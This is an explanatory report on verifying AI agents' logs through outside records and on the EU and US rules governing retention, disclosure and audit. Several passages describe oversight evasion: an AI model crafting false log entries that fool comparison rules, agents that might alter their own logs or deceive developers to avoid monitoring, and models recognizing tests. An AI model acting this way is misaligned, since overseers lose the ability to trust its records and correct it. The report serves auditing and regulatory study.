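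*Hearsay* contains the best test of this approach so far. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the harness and the model, and another where the harness acted on its environment. They checked these outside records against the harness's log in both directions, to find events omitted from the log and entries that had been invented or changed. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs and wrongly flagged none of 84 genuine ones as altered. People and AI models that only read the logs did much worse. In an earlier set of 115 altered logs, a human panel identified 37%, and one AI model identified 85% but also called 42% of the genuine logs altered.

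Dai and colleagues made the outside record hard to avoid by running each agent's only network connection through the recorder. The harness couldn't write to the recorder's files. They also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the outside record. Comparing the two would therefore have exposed an operator who rewrote the outside record, at least while the provider kept its copies.

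The comparison has limits. When an AI model was given the rules and tried to get false entries past them, all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. A one-line fix stopped every attempt in the next round but caused a few false alarms. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) compared a log with a second record and caught every omission introduced for the test, but it notes that an action missing from both would go undetected. The tests in *Hearsay* lasted at most seven minutes each, and longer, more complicated sessions may be harder to compare.

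Sometimes the outsider holds only a total. Suppose a cloud company bills for 12,400 commands from the agent in April, but the agent's logs contain 12,393. At least seven are missing. If 20 of the logged entries are duplicates, then 27 are missing, and with 27 duplicates and 27 missing commands the totals would match. Matching individual request numbers avoids this problem and identifies the missing commands. A network gateway can provide a similar total for traffic, although a few large transfers may look the same as many small ones.

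### Estimating what every log missed

Even if no single record is complete, an auditor can estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose the agent's log shows 80 changes to a customer's files, a separate comparison of the files before and after shows 60, and 48 appear in both. The log therefore recorded 48 of the 60 changes found by the comparison, or 80%. If it recorded 80% of all changes, there were 100 in total. The two records together contain 92 different changes, so about eight appear in neither.

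Theodoro tested this by repeatedly shutting down the software that delivered an agent's logs. The estimated range included the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Another 23 planned runs had technical problems, many apparently because the laptop went to sleep or ran low on battery. Counting those as failures lowers the result to just under 90%. The second record had to be of a different kind, because with two logs that failed at the same moments, the range included the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

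The method assumes that the other record is as likely to show actions missing from the log as actions that are in it. When Theodoro simulated 20% more loss for actions that the other record couldn't show, the estimated range contained the true number only 19% of the time, and nothing in the result revealed the error. Capture-recapture therefore suits accidental losses. The estimate fails when someone hides evidence, because they choose what to remove. For the deleted database, the auditor would do better to get the host's full list of commands and check each one against the agent's log.

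## What AI law requires developers to keep, disclose and prove

An auditor can compare two records only if both still exist, and AI developers have mostly decided for themselves how long to keep theirs. The European Union and several American states have begun to limit that freedom and to penalize misleading answers to officials. Few of these laws give any rights to a private auditor, such as the one the insurer sent to investigate the deleted database.

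### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act applies its main logging duties only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where logs must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Developers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events to record.

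Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Data protection law can change the period. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control, so the duty depends on how the developer designs the product. If the system runs on the developer's servers, the deployer may have no logs to keep. If it runs on the deployer's machines, the developer can truthfully tell an auditor that it has no logs. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or an outside witness.

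Six months would still be a big improvement on 30 days. Suppose customers take 90 days on average to complain about a failure, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare. The log would be gone before the complaint arrived in 72% of cases under a 30-day rule (*e*^(−30/90)) and in 13% under a six-month rule.

No developer has to comply with these articles yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change their wording but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, so even in 2029 the developer in the database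 case could still delete its logs after 30 days.

The omnibus also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act, order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess its compliance. This power is already in force. Such an order resembles a litigation hold, except that a regulator imposes it and nobody has to expect a lawsuit. With some exceptions, the power covers AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It would cover Anthropic's Claude Code but not Cursor running Claude, the combination in the PocketOS deletion, because different companies made Cursor and Claude. An order must also relate to a duty under the Act, and few of those duties apply to coding agents.

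An authority with good reason to ask for a high-risk system's logs will be entitled to them, but a private auditor will still need a contract to get them. After a serious incident, the provider will have to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

### Questions from Brussels

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A lawyer may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

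The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to dozens of companies, according to the headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In November the Commission put more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

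Only the developers can answer these questions fully. The European Union's *Article 92* therefore lets the Commission test a model itself if the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission decides what access it needs, by what technical means and by when. It can demand the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's employees have.

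The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's access. A developer that can't see the queries will find it harder to give them special treatment, though the model may still recognize a test from its content.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with any developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict reading would be awkward, because groups like METR gained their experience by working under agreements with developers.

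So the Commission, unlike an evaluator working by agreement, can largely choose its own evidence. Its power to enter buildings is narrower. Under the omnibus, AI Office inspectors can copy records, question staff and seal premises, but only in the EU and only for AI systems the Office supervises. They can also inspect remotely, which matters when a developer's offices and servers are in California.

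### What a refusal or a misleading answer costs

The maximum fines depend on whether the Commission is investigating a model or an AI system built on one. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts in each cell, except for smaller companies in the right-hand column.

| Developer's conduct | General-purpose model (Article 101) | AI system under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a binding demand for information or access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 3% or €15 million, plus daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover |
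| Gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |

Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent, so the Commission can fine a developer that carelessly omits a set of transcripts from its answer.

For AI systems, the maximum fine for misleading the AI Office is lower than the maximum for refusing to answer. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion has broken the Act, and an honest answer would lead to the maximum fine of €1.2 billion. A misleading answer could add €400 million. If the AI Office imposed both maximums, a developer that lied would be fined €1.6 billion if caught and nothing otherwise, so lying would lower its expected fine unless the chance of being caught was at least 75%. If the case concerned a model instead of a system, a misleading answer could add €1.2 billion, and the break-even chance would fall to 50%.

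Besides imposing fines, the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing the European market would cost most developers far more than a fine of 3% of one year's turnover. The Commission can also temporarily block a model before opening formal proceedings if the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of an infringement.

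In practice, much still depends on what developers report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

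### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose a systemic risk. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search.

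Signatories also agree to give outside researchers free access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules for testing and disclosure. But the developer selects the evaluators and largely determines what they see. An evaluator who is refused a file can't compel the developer to produce it, but can complain to the AI Office, which would then have to decide whether to use its own powers.

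### Three American states

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids the larger of these developers from misrepresenting how far they follow their own safety frameworks. A statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances isn't a violation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, the EU can fine a developer with $40 billion in revenue up to $1.2 billion for a misleading answer about a model.

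SB 53 also lets a developer redact trade secrets or security details from the documents it must publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The attorney general or a court can then check whether the stated reason was true.

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deleted database wouldn't qualify. An agent that altered its own logs might. But the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, and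 often no one else knows about it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The attorney general can sue large developers for failing to report or for making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A 72-hour deadline gives a developer less time to polish its account, but the report may be wrong simply because the developer hasn't finished investigating, so auditors should read it alongside later corrections.

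Neither state requires an independent audit. California only makes large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments, so a developer can legally refuse an evaluator's request for transcripts. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028 under SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. This could give auditors some of the leverage that financial auditors have, since a developer will need an auditor to complete the audit each year. But if developers can choose among auditors, they may prefer one who accepts a narrow scope. The audits will be much more useful if auditors can draw their own samples and must report any limits on their scope.

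### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord that also provides for outside auditors. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
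- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same question;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and oversees repairs.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to dates with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

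There are also no rules on who may be an auditor. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define the necessary qualifications, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design. Desai runs a business that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. One company could meet the December deadline by giving its auditor the full list of transcripts, and another by supplying a slide presentation.

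The four layers don't give the auditor a right to choose evidence, and the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. If a company refuses to hand over evidence, the auditor can protest to the committee or resign. The government can't impose penalties under the accord, though the companies acknowledged in it that some of these steps might later become law.

### What Cruise left out

American regulators have punished one AI company for incomplete reports. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

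Cruise had video of the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise. Staff played the video in the meetings but didn't mention the dragging, and connection problems seem to have interrupted the playback. Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, described the collision but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it heard about the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

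In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, which also put the company under closer supervision for at least two years. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

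The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount for a company of Cruise's size. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more, because it couldn't run driverless cars in California without them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited the cost and growing competition.

Cruise's reports were misleading because of what they omitted, though much of what Cruise wrote was accurate and nobody had altered the video. Regulators could establish this because Cruise had a duty to report the crash, and because they could demand the full recording and compare it with the report. The criminal law that prosecutors used covers false records that anyone makes to obstruct a federal matter, so it could also apply to an AI developer that deliberately misled a federal agency. But a developer has no general federal duty to report that its coding agent deleted a database,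 and silence is much harder to punish without such a duty.

### When a European court presumes a defect

In most European countries, people who sue a company have far weaker rights to its documents than they would in the United States. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, changes this for claims about defective products, which now include software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The previous rules still cover older products.

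PocketOS couldn't use the directive, because only individuals can claim and data used for professional purposes isn't covered. Suppose instead that a coding agent deletes the only copy of someone's family photographs while tidying her laptop. Under Article 9, she must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. This eases the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe, because plausibility is easier to show than a defect.

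If the developer doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. The claimant must still prove her loss and that the defect caused it, although the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect. The developer can rebut these presumptions, for example with a log of the claimant telling the agent to empty the folder.

A claimant can rely on the European presumption that a product is defective without proving that the developer meant to hide anything. American courts can make a similar presumption against a company that disobeys an order to produce documents, but for lost electronic records Rule 37(e) requires intent. The European presumption is more limited in one respect, because it concerns defectiveness and doesn't require the court to decide what the missing document contained.

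Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it is unclear whether the presumption applies to a log that the developer deleted before anyone complained. If it doesn't, a short retention period would protect the developer in Europe much as it does in the United States. Even then, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Under the directive's preamble, she needn't explain how the AI system works to establish that difficulty.

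She could also show that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The preamble gives the example of a product without the logging that the law requires. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a developer that sells a high-risk system without proper logging could therefore face a presumption of defect. The maker of an ordinary coding agent won't face that risk unless another law requires logging.
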